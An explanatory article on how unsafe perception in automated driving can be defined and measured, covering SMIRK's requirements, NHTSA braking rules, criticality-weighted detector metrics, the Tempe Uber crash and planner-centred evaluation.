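In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) adapted these requirements for SMIRK, an emergency braking system, and tested the system against them. SMIRK is open-source software that brakes for pedestrians and runs only in a driving simulator. Its safety case, the documented argument and evidence that a system is safe enough, covers the part that recognises pedestrians.

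SMIRK's top requirement is to start emergency braking if, and only if, the vehicle is about to hit a pedestrian. This rules out both missed pedestrians and what the developers call ghost braking, emergency braking when no pedestrian is in the way. They judged that either could kill. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian SMIRK has missed, but cannot counteract a sudden unnecessary stop.

Borg and colleagues quantify "about to" using the time to collision, which is the time until two objects meet if both keep their present motion. A radar tracks whatever is ahead, and the software works out the time from the distance and the relative speed. When the result is under 4 seconds, SMIRK sends the latest camera image to a neural network, which must recognise the object if it is a pedestrian. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, the car covers about 78 metres in 4 seconds, so the network has to recognise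 a standing pedestrian from that distance. If it does, and further checks (including one for unfamiliar inputs) do not reject the detection, the car brakes as hard as it can.

No network will recognise every pedestrian in every frame, so the developers added detailed performance requirements. The table compares these requirements with the results of the final tests, which used pedestrian figures that had not appeared in the training images.

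| Requirement when the time to collision is under 4 seconds | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 m | At least 93% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 1,000 images within 80 m | At most 1 | 0.15 |
| Sequences of five frames with more than one miss, within 80 m | At most 1% | 2.3% |
| Position error within 80 m | At most 50 cm | 12.8 cm at worst |
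| Images processed per second | At least 10 | About 19 at the slowest |

SMIRK fails the fourth requirement as written, which allows more than one miss in at most 1% of five-frame sequences. Borg and colleagues tested against a limit of 3% instead, so they report that SMIRK meets every requirement.

The 93% limit comes from an example in published guidance on safety cases. The developers then checked that it was workable for SMIRK, but they did not derive it from the number of misses that would make a collision likely. The averages can also hide poor performance in rare cases. SMIRK missed 22% of pedestrians who were entering or leaving the camera's view, so that the box touched the edge of the image. Only 1,031 of the 208,884 test images were of this kind, so these misses barely affected the overall figures.

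Some of the counted errors may not matter. In one image, the network found the pedestrian but drew a much smaller box than the true one. The true box was probably so large because a single pixel of the pedestrian was visible below the arm. The boxes' overlap was only 0.3, so the image counted as a false detection, although braking would have been the right response.

The developers then tested the complete system in 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course. SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s (58 km/h), which had hardly slowed when it hit her. In the other, braking cut the speed from 11 m/s to about 3 m/s before the impact. In both cases the network recognised the pedestrian in time to meet its requirement, but the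 car did not have enough room to stop. In another 13 scenarios, the objects were spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids, and SMIRK never braked for them.

These results apply to a very narrow range of conditions. SMIRK's operational design domain, the set of conditions for which it is designed, is a rural road in clear daylight with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The dataset contains eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue: six adults in casual or business clothes, a boy and a male construction worker. The developers trained the network on three of them and kept three others for the final tests. They also limited the requirement to upright people, so someone sitting or lying in the road falls outside it. Borg and colleagues could write a complete set of requirements largely because they had defined "pedestrian" so narrowly.

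### Defining by test

Regulators often describe a test that the car must pass instead of defining a pedestrian. For example, in May 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), the system must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake for them at speeds up to 45 mph (72 km/h).

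NHTSA's pedestrian trials use adult and child mannequins in place of real people. Depending on the trial, the mannequin crosses the road, stands in it or moves along it, and the car must stop without touching it. NHTSA doesn't have to define a pedestrian because it specifies the mannequin, its path, the lighting and the car's speed, so any laboratory can repeat the trial. If the car reported the same mannequin in a shop window as a pedestrian, that would be a false detection.

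With this kind of definition, a mistake in the test procedure is also a mistake in the requirement. NHTSA had to correct such a mistake in November 2024, in the trial where an obstruction initially hides the pedestrian (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024).

Most manufacturers currently have until 1 September 2029 to comply. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed extending this deadline to 1 September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The public still has to comment, and the 2029 date stands until NHTSA adopts the new one, although the ​announcement's headline, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the change sound final. NHTSA says it proposed the delay because, in preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars did not consistently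 avoid contact at high speed and in low light.

The dispute is also about ghost braking. A car that braked for every object would do very well in trials with a mannequin in the road, and NHTSA is now asking for data on false alarms and the dangers of unexpected braking. Harris and colleagues quote the president of the main car makers' association, who said in 2024 that the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". Road-safety campaigners object instead to the delay. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety call it unnecessary and say it puts road users in further danger.

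A car that passes has shown that it can stop for these mannequins in these situations. This is weaker evidence that it will stop for a wheelchair user, a person lying in the road or a pedestrian in heavy rain. The rule also does not require the car to brake for pedestrians when it is travelling above 45 mph. A few successful runs cannot establish a low failure rate either, since a car that fails one run in ten would still pass five in a row 59% of the time.

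The trials also test the whole car rather than its perception. A car passes if it stops in time, even if its detector misses the mannequin in several frames or draws the bounding box badly.

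## Which missed or false detections are dangerous?

With perfect labels for every pedestrian and vehicle in their test recordings, engineers could list every mistake a detector makes, but most of those mistakes would never hurt anyone. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) examined perception errors on two public driving datasets and found that between 65% and 93% of them fell below its chosen thresholds for a critical error. Standard detector scores do not separate these errors from the dangerous ones.

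### What average precision leaves out

Engineers usually rank detectors by average precision, which combines two simpler measures:

- precision = correct detections ÷ all detections
- recall = real objects detected ÷ all real objects

Average precision summarises the trade-off between the two over a series of falling confidence thresholds:

*AP* = sum of (*R*ₙ − *R*ₙ₋₁) × *P*ₙ

Here *P*ₙ and *R*ₙ are the precision and recall at the *n*th threshold. A perfect detector scores 1.

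Precision and recall give every object the same weight. Suppose a scene contains ten objects and two detectors each find nine of them, with no false detections. One misses a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane, and the other misses a child standing in the car's own lane. Both have a recall of 90% and a precision of 100%.

The choice of test images can also hide dangerous misses. Researchers often test pedestrian detectors on a "reasonable" subset, selected by how much of each person is visible and their height in pixels. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) points out that this can exclude pedestrians who are especially important for safety. For example, the subset might leave out a person stepping out from behind a van because too little of them is visible.

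### The same miss at two speeds

Whether a miss is dangerous depends partly on whether the car can still stop. Its stopping distance is:

*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ (2 × *b*)

- *v* is the car's speed
- *t* is its reaction time
- *b* is its braking rate

The table uses a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a braking rate of 6 m/s² on a dry road or 3 m/s² on a wet one. In each case, a person is standing in the lane 60 metres ahead.

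| Speed and road | Stopping distance | Time left before the car must react |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h, dry | 23 m | 2.7 s |
| 50 km/h, wet | 39 m | 1.5 s |
| 100 km/h, dry | 78 m | None |
| 100 km/h, wet | 142 m | None |

At 50 km/h on a dry road, a detector that processes ten frames a second could miss the person for the next 26 frames and the car could still avoid a collision. At 100 km/h, the car cannot stop in time even if the detector finds the person immediately.

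The miss still matters at 100 km/h because it changes the speed of the impact. If the car detects her at 60 metres, it hits her at about 53 km/h. If the detector misses her for one more second, the impact is at about 85 km/h. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, estimate the probability that a pedestrian dies with a formula that other researchers fitted to real accidents:

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(8.0941 − 0.0012 × *V*² − 0.0525 × *A*))

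*V* is the impact speed in km/h and *A* is the pedestrian's age. For a 40-year-old, the extra second raises the probability of death from about 7% to about 93%.

### Giving each object a weight

One remedy is to keep precision and recall but give important objects more weight. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, assign each object a criticality between 0 and 1. They calculate it from three scores, each with the same formula:

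score = max(0, 1 − (*x* ÷ *Z*)²)

- for the distance score, *x* is the object's present distance from the car
- for the path score, *x* is how close the object will come if it and the car keep their present motion
- for the time score, *x* is the time until that closest point

*Z* is a limit that engineers choose separately for each score, and the score is zero beyond it. The three scores then combine:

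criticality = 1 − (1 − distance score) × (1 − path score) × (1 − time score)

One high score is therefore enough to make an object critical. The table applies the formula to a car travelling at 50 km/h, with limits of 30 metres, 20 metres and 8 seconds taken from one of Ceccarelli and Montecchi's examples.

| Missed object | Distance score | Path score | Time score | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
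| Child standing in the lane, 20 m ahead | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Parked car, 50 m ahead and 3.5 m to the side | 0 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Car in the same lane, 30 m ahead at the same speed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these limits, the parked car is almost as critical as the child because the moving car will pass close to it. Reducing the path limit to 5 metres and the time limit to 2 seconds would cut the parked car's criticality to 0.51.

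The last row is more worrying because it describes the missed lead car in the earlier following-distance example, which ended in a collision. Two cars at the same speed are not getting closer, so Ceccarelli and Montecchi set the path and time scores to zero. A distance limit of 50 metres would raise the criticality to 0.64. The formula also leaves out braking distance, so the person standing 60 metres ahead has a criticality of 1 at both 50 and 100 km/h.

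Ceccarelli and Montecchi use these weights to define a safety-weighted recall, which is roughly the detected objects' share of the total criticality. Suppose three objects have criticalities of 1, 0.2 and 0.2. Missing any one of them gives an ordinary recall of 67%, but the weighted recall is 29% if the missed object is the first and 86% if it is either of the others. A similar weighted precision penalises false detections more heavily when they appear close to the car or on a collision course. Combining the two gives a weighted version of average precision.

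One study compared nine detectors on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, counting only cars and trying 1,500 combinations of limits. The weighted ranking of the detectors differed from the ordinary one in 567 combinations when a detection had to be within half a metre of the car's true position, and in 1,425 when it had to be within 4 metres.

The detectors that changed places at the top of the ranking were nearly tied. In one example, the detector with the best average precision led another by 0.722 to 0.717 but trailed it by 0.7895 to 0.7903 on the weighted measure. The two detectors that used only cameras were far behind the others, and at the half-metre limit they stayed at the bottom in every combination.

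### Who would be hit, and how hard

Ceccarelli and Montecchi's criticality depends on position and motion, so a lorry and a cyclist in the same place at the same speed get the same weight. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, also consider the likely injury, in a metric they first presented in 2020. For a detector without a tracker, it is roughly:

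safety score = detection quality × relevance factor × time factor

Detection quality combines the number of errors with the accuracy of the bounding boxes. The time factor falls as the detector takes longer to report an object, and reaches zero when the delay equals the car's braking time. The relevance factor depends on the worst collision a missed object could cause: 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injuries, 0.5 for serious injuries and 0 for a high probability of death.

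A missed object counts as critical if it would come closer than the RSS safety distance within the car's braking time plus 10%. The metric is therefore sensitive to the weather. At 50 km/h, this time window is about 2.5 seconds on the dry road in the earlier example and 5.1 seconds on the wet one.

Volk and colleagues illustrate the metric with a street scene from KITTI, another public dataset. They increased the recorded speeds to create a hypothetical collision, so the example doesn't show how dangerous the original situation was. The detector found five of the nine objects and made no false detections, giving it a recall of 55.6% and a precision of 100%. Two of the four missed objects were critical, and one of those was a cyclist who would probably have died in a collision. The relevance factor was therefore 0, and so was the safety score. If all four missed objects had been irrelevant,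 the recall would have been the same but the safety score would have been above 0.

They also compared three well-known detectors on KITTI and on a simulated motorway. Mean average precision is the mean of the average precision scores for each object type.

| Detector | KITTI: mean average precision | KITTI: safety score | Motorway: recall | Motorway: safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
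| Faster-RCNN | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| RRC | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

On the motorway, RRC found only 4% of the objects but had the highest safety score of the three detectors. Volk and colleagues explain that it found the most objects that could be involved in a collision. But they classify any score up to 0.2 as "insufficient, high risk of fatality", and all three detectors scored in that range, so none would be acceptable there.

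Gamerdinger and colleagues, from the same research group, later simplified the metric. They argue that detection time and collisions are so closely related that a metric should not include both, and that RSS distances do not identify the relevant objects well enough in dangerous situations. The new metric multiplies each object's criticality by the severity of a possible collision and gives extra weight to the worst cases.

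### Pedestrians the detector must not miss

A detector can score well on average even if it misses someone directly in front of the car. *From Evaluation to Verification* (Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues, 2021) proposes a stricter measure, the greatest distance up to which the detector finds every pedestrian in the test, so a single close miss reduces it sharply.

One study tested a network that classifies each pixel of an image, using 1,196 pedestrians in a driving simulator. A pedestrian counted as found if the overlap between the predicted and true pixels reached a set minimum. The network missed nobody within 54 metres when the minimum was 0.15, and nobody within 33 metres when it was 0.5. At 50 km/h, 33 metres is enough to stop on the dry road in the earlier example but not on the wet one, where the car needs 39 metres.

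All the scenes were in daylight, and the researchers had removed the most crowded images. The sample was also small. Even if all 1,196 pedestrians had been within range, finding every one would not rule out a miss rate of about 1 in 400.

*Towards Safety-Aware Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Systems* (Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues, 2022) introduced a worst-case time to collision, because distance alone does not show whether a pedestrian could step into the road. This is the earliest time at which the area the pedestrian could have reached by then, including by changing direction, overlaps with the area the car could have reached.

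This measure has a blind spot when the car is moving slowly, because a car creeping forward takes a long time to reach even someone very close. Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, correct for this by combining a time score and a distance score, both calculated with the same kind of curve as Ceccarelli and Montecchi's:

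criticality = (2 × time score + distance score) ÷ 3

They used this criticality to train two detectors, so that errors on critical pedestrians counted more. For the evaluation, they defined a critical zone by a worst-case time to collision under 1.7 seconds and a distance under 20 metres. Only 159 of about 7,700 pedestrian instances in the nuScenes test images were in this zone, so the other 98% largely determined the ordinary scores.

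For the better of the two detectors, the new training raised recall in the critical zone from 91.8% to 95.0%, or from about 13 misses to 8. Its average precision fell slightly, from 0.476 to 0.474. An engineer choosing between the two versions by average precision would pick the one that missed more critical pedestrians, although a difference of five misses is too small to be conclusive.

The zone's limits also depend on the conditions. Lyssenko and colleagues based the 1.7 seconds on braking from an urban speed limit of 30 mph (48 km/h). A car at 50 km/h needs 39 metres to stop on the wet road in the earlier example, yet a person standing 30 metres ahead is outside the critical zone.

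### How much braking does a miss require?

Kaul and colleagues avoid some of these arbitrary weights by calculating how hard the car would have to brake. For an object that is not moving, their formula becomes:

required braking = *v*² ÷ (2 × (*R* − *v* × *t*))

*R* is the distance to the object, and *v* and *t* are again the car's speed and reaction time. For the person 60 metres ahead, the required deceleration is 1.8 m/s² at 50 km/h and 8.4 m/s² at 100 km/h. If the car is travelling at 50 km/h and the detector misses her until she is 30 metres away, the car has to brake at 4.2 m/s², which is possible on the dry road but not on the wet one.

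A long miss can be less dangerous than a short one that happens when the car needs to brake hard. Kaul and colleagues record the highest braking required during each miss. In one recording, the perception system missed a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds, but the required braking never exceeded 2.4 m/s².

The result still depends on assumptions about reaction time and motion. Kaul and colleagues first discard objects that could not collide with the car within five seconds. This filter ignores lanes and traffic rules, so it can keep a vehicle that is safely in another lane. They recommend the method for finding errors worth examining and say it does not replace tests in which the car reacts to what it perceives.

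Choosing a threshold is no easier with more familiar measures. According to Gamerdinger and colleagues, published limits for a critical time to collision range from 1 to 4 seconds. At 100 km/h, the person 60 metres ahead is 2.2 seconds away, so failing to detect her is critical under a 4-second limit but not under a 1-second limit.

Different measures can also rate the same errors differently. *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2024) compared object criticality with a measure of how much detection errors change the car's planned path. Across 894 scenes, the rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 means they put the scenes in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. In one scene, the measures ranked two detectors in opposite order.

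This comparison cannot show which measure is closer to the real danger, since neither counts collisions. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) tests its own measure more directly, by comparing it with collision rates in a simulator. That measure uses simple conditions on the detected boxes.

### Using criticality on the road

Most of these measures need ground truth. Engineers can use them on labelled recordings to compare detectors or decide which errors to fix, but a monitor on the road cannot calculate the criticality of a child the detector has missed.

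A monitor can still calculate the criticality of objects that the detector reports. In *Object criticality for safer navigation*, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024) tried using it to recover detections below the confidence threshold, by keeping every box with a high criticality regardless of its confidence score. In one scene, this recovered a bus, and the planned path moved closer to the one based on ground truth.

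Over ten driving sequences, however, the rule made planning worse. The planned path's average difference from the path based on ground truth rose from 79.0 to 81.4 on the paper's scale, because the rule also kept many boxes that contained no real object. The opposite rule, which discards confident detections with low criticality, reduced the difference to 43.8. Neither rule can help when the detector produces no box at all for an object.

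### Needless braking

A false detection can also be dangerous if the car brakes for it and the driver behind is too close. Kaul and colleagues measure this danger separately from that of missed objects, as the speed that the car would lose. They calculate the braking that the false object would require, average it over the frames in which braking is needed, and multiply by the duration of the error.

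In one example, a nonexistent vehicle stayed in the world model for 19 seconds, about 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 8 m/s. The required braking never exceeded 1.6 m/s², but over the whole period it added up to a speed loss of 7.2 m/s (26 km/h). A measure based only on the worst frame would have made this error seem minor.

Regulators have had to judge how dangerous needless braking is. In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after receiving 354 complaints in nine months. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), drivers said the cars had braked suddenly at motorway speeds while driver-assistance features were on, sometimes repeatedly on the same journey.

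NHTSA closed the investigation, which by then covered about 695,000 cars, on 29 June 2026. It announced the decision on 2 July (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). NHTSA's closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), describes cars typically losing 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds. Drivers saw no vehicle ahead that could explain the braking, and many reported sunshine and shadows on the road. Most pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA identified no crashes or injuries.

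The agency cited a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers". The cars had stayed in their lanes, and the gap to the vehicle behind had not shrunk enough to cause a collision. By a rough calculation, if a car loses 20 mph evenly over three seconds and the driver behind does not react, the gap shrinks by about 13 metres. A driver following two seconds behind at 70 mph has a gap of about 63 metres, but one following 10 metres behind would hit the car.

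Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. In early 2022, Tesla had released software updates aimed at the problem. But NHTSA noticed that complaints had coincided with a recall, news coverage and the opening of the investigation itself, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of how often the cars braked.

NHTSA stated that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect, so the decision does not mean that needless braking is harmless. The cars also had drivers who could press the accelerator, unlike a driverless taxi. SMIRK's developers, by contrast, assumed that a driver could not counteract ghost braking.

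NHTSA based its judgement on the speed the cars lost, their position in the lane, the gap behind them and the absence of crashes. It did not establish what, if anything, the cars had falsely detected.

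## Can unsafe perception be defined by its effect on the vehicle?

Criticality scores rate each missed or false detection separately, so they can leave out failures like the one in the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The car detected the victim 5.6 seconds before impact but did not predict that she would cross in front of it until it was too late to stop.

### The Tempe crash

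The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the sequence of events from the car's data. The car, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) at night. The woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, away from any crosswalk.

| Time before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
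| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
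| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software used the label to predict where an object would go. It generally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and it treated an "other" object as standing still. It also used the object's earlier positions, which would have shown that the woman was moving sideways across the road. But whenever the label changed, the software discarded those positions.

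Many of these outputs look harmless on their own. The danger came from the sequence of labels and from what the tracker did each time the label changed. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the software placed an object in the next lane and labelled it "bicycle", which was partly right because the object was a woman pushing a bicycle. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was then about 50 metres from the point of impact and could have stopped in about 42 metres within the system's own braking limits. At 1.5 seconds, it had about 28 metres left and needed about 40.

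The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake hard. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking. The software also would not brake hard if doing so could make a collision less severe but not prevent it. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The crash had other causes besides perception. The NTSB found that the car's safety operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity if she had been watching the road. Uber's system also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving.

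### A safely approximate world model

The crash suggests defining perception as unsafe when it leads the system to an action that would be unsafe in the real world. By this definition, the perception was unsafe because it led the software to treat carrying on as safe, not because calling the woman a bicycle is unsafe in itself.

Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020), in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, give a version of this definition for the world model. They call a model "safely approximate" if every action that is safe according to the model is also safe in reality. With *M* for the model and *W* for the world:

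for every action *a*: if *a* is safe in *M*, then *a* is safe in *W*

A model can be safely approximate even if it rules out some paths that are safe on the road, for example by representing a pedestrian as half a metre wider than she is. Uber's model was not safely approximate 2.6 seconds before the crash, because continuing at 44 mph was safe in the model but not on the road.

A missed pedestrian can violate the condition by making a dangerous action look safe, but a falsely detected one cannot, because it only removes actions from the list of safe ones. Taken literally, the condition counts a model with a wall on every side of the car as safely approximate, because that model contains no safe actions. But needless braking can be dangerous, so a usable definition must also require that the model leaves the car enough safe actions to drive normally.

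The condition covers every action, including ones the planner never evaluates. Suppose the detector misses a car in the next lane. Changing lanes is then safe in the model but dangerous in reality, so the model fails the condition even if the planned path stays in its lane. This makes the condition strict but independent of the planner.

Jha and colleagues describe their paper as conceptual, with no mathematics or case study. They propose keeping the model accurate by using it to predict the next sensor readings. Measuring whether perception leads to unsafe actions requires a more specific method, such as running a planner.

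### Comparing plans

A planner-centred metric runs the same planner twice, once with the objects that are really there and once with the objects the detector reported. If the two plans are the same, the detector's errors made no difference. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, introduced the best-known example, PKL (planning KL-divergence). Their planner is a neural network trained on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle trajectories. It divides the area around the car into small squares and estimates the probability that the car will be in each one at a series of future times. For each of those times, the metric calculates:

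*D* = sum over all squares of *P* × ln(*P* ÷ *Q*)

- *P* is the probability of the square when the planner receives the true objects
- *Q* is its probability when the planner receives the detected objects

PKL adds up the results for all the future times, and a perfect detector scores 0. Suppose there are two squares, one where the car has stopped for a pedestrian and one where it has driven on. Given the true objects, the planner assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the detector misses the pedestrian and the probabilities become 0.1 and 0.9, *D* is about 1.76. If it instead misses a parked car behind the vehicle and the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12, *D* is about 0.002.

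PKL doesn't require anyone to choose a distance or time limit, because its planner learned from recorded driving which objects affect a car's path. When Philion and colleagues showed people scenes in which PKL disagreed with standard metrics, the people sided with PKL 79% of the time.

*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) found that PKL broadly agrees with average precision over a whole dataset but differs from it at high speed, at intersections, at night and in rain. One detector had a mean average precision of 0.49 both when the car was stationary and when it was moving slowly, but its PKL was 0.13 when stationary and 1.24 when moving slowly, so its mistakes mattered far more once the car was moving.

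PKL measures how much the plan changes, not how dangerous the change is. Slowing down for a pedestrian who isn't there can score as badly as failing to slow down for one who is. The planner also has no route, so at an intersection it has no information about whether the car is supposed to turn. And a plan can stay the same even when its calculated risk becomes much higher. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) gives an example in which false objects near the car hardly changed its behaviour, and so hardly affected PKL, but greatly changed the costs that the planner calculated.

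Pham Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, score the braking decision. They ran one detector on a low-resolution and a high-resolution version of each image, passed both results to the same braking controller, and compared its commands with what the true scene required. The controller lost points for braking too little, braking unnecessarily and changing its command. The high-resolution version changed the score in 2,893 of 34,149 frames and made it worse in 47% of those.

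A better detection can lead to a worse decision if another part of the system is flawed. In one frame, the sharper image let the detector find a bus it had missed. The bus was outside the car's path, but the software wrongly estimated that it was inside, so the controller braked hard when it didn't need to. The new detection would improve an ordinary detector score, but it is harmful under a definition based on the car's actions.

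### Counting missed frames

Engineers can also work backwards from a crash to the sequence of errors that would cause it. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* does this for a car approaching a stopped car. The tracker drops the stopped car from the world model only after the detector misses it nine times in a row. Five more misses then lead to a crash. The hazardous pattern is therefore 14 missed frames in a row, or 1.4 seconds at ten frames a second.

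This definition is simple, and a computer can check it on labelled video. But the paper's experiment uses single images and counts any missed car in a region directly ahead as hazardous.

The estimated risk depends heavily on whether a single miss or a run of misses counts as unsafe. The paper's safety case uses an upper estimate of 23% for the chance of a miss in any frame, and assumes that the car meets a stopped car every 500 metres while travelling at 40 km/h. If every miss caused a crash, there would be a crash about every three minutes. If a crash required 14 misses in a row, and misses were independent, the chance of such a run would be roughly one in 800 million. The first figure overstates the risk because a single miss is usually harmless, while the second understates it because misses tend to occur together, as the light and the distance barely change from one frame to the next.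 Only tests on recorded sequences can show how often 14 misses occur in a row.

The paper also proposes a monitor that predicts misses from driving conditions such as the weather, the time of day and the brightness and contrast of the image. It sorted 6,127 training images into ten groups and learned a rule for each, which engineers can read and question. The rules are "fuzzy", meaning that an image can belong to a group to some degree. Two of the groups predicted misses, and the typical example of one was a very dark image of a city street on a clear night.

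The paper first excluded those two groups from the operational design domain. It then compared the monitor with other monitors that received the same information, using the remaining validation images (about 2,285). The table shows the results for hazardous misses.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.43 |
| Naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.39 |
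| Decision tree | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.40 |
| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.77 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.03 |

The fuzzy monitor caught none of the roughly 11 hazardous misses and needlessly rejected about 3% of the images. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have had the same safety gain without needlessly rejecting any images. The paper's explanation that little hazard was left to prevent after the exclusions is plausible. But these numbers do not support the paper's conclusion that the monitor improves safety.

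The small differences between the other monitors also mean little. Every row uses the same unmonitored detector, so safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total in each, but the totals range from 0.0038 to 0.0057.

### Staying inside a safe set

A control-invariant set is a set of safe states that the car can always stay inside, because from every state at least one action keeps it in the set. When one car follows another, a state could consist of the gap between them and their speeds. The set would leave out states in which the cars have not yet collided but braking can no longer prevent a collision.

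Perception is then safe if the controller's response to it keeps the car inside the set. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* uses a "perception contract", which specifies the outputs the vision system may give in each true state. Suppose the true gap is 30 metres, and the controller keeps the car inside the set as long as the reported gap is below 36 metres. A report of 33 metres is wrong but safe, and one of 40 metres is unsafe.

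The contract starts from the true state, which the car does not know while driving, so the method reverses it. It takes the reported value, estimates which true states could have produced it, and gives the controller the riskiest of them. If the vision system reports 40 metres and the true gap could be from 30 to 45 metres, the controller acts as if the gap were 30 metres.

The paper proves that the corrected car stays inside the set under three conditions:

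- the controller would be safe if perception were perfect
- the true state is always among the estimated ones
- any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one

The third condition is reasonable for a car that only has to avoid the car in front. It may not hold if another car is close behind, since hard braking could be right for a gap of 30 metres ahead and dangerous for a gap of 45.

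The researchers tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a car that had to stay in its lane behind another vehicle. They collected about 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs over three hours of simulated driving, and trained a network on them to estimate the possible true states. They then ran 54 scenarios, which combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54. With the learned vision system, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear skies. In the other 45, it either left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead.

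The correction made 33 of those 45 scenarios safe. In these, the car took on average 2.8% longer to finish than it did with perfect perception, so the method did not achieve safety by stopping the car. In the other 12, the estimated states sometimes did not include the true one. On separate test data, the estimates included the true state 91.2% of the time, but the proof requires 100%, so it does not cover the tested system.

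The method would be hard to extend to a busy street. The simulated car had to estimate only its angle to the lane, its distance from the lane centre and the gap to one vehicle. A street has an unknown number of pedestrians, and the set of possible true states would have to include pedestrians whom the detector has not reported.

### The same error in a different vehicle

If unsafe perception depends on what the vehicle does, a change to the vehicle can turn a harmless error into a dangerous one. The effect can be large. In the CARLA experiment, three steering controllers used the same vision system and correction method, but one was safe in all 15 of the scenarios that had previously failed, another in 12 and the third in only 6.

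Pham Cong and Luong found similar differences between planners. In 79 frames, switching to the sharper image changed the scores of both a braking controller and a learned planner, and in 40 of those frames it improved one score and worsened the other. This does not prove that the same detection was safe for one and dangerous for the other, because the learned planner's score measured its distance from the recorded path. In another of their tests, which did use a safety score, better detections changed the score of one published planner in 45 of 1,440 situations and that of another in only 5.

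The outcome also depends on the car's speed and on how other people behave. A car can avoid a person 60 metres ahead at 50 km/h but not at 100. After the Tempe crash, Volvo simulated how its own emergency braking would have performed with ideal sensors, using 20 variations in the woman's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of them because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

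After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's label changes, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. The new software can therefore predict that an object is crossing the road even if its label keeps switching between "vehicle" and "bicycle", so the same label changes would have been much less dangerous.

Uber also removed the one-second delay and let the software use emergency braking to make a collision less severe. Suppose the new software had received the same perception outputs and still recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. If it had quickly reached the old maximum braking rate of 7 m/s², as the new settings allow, the car would have hit the woman at about 23 mph instead of 39.

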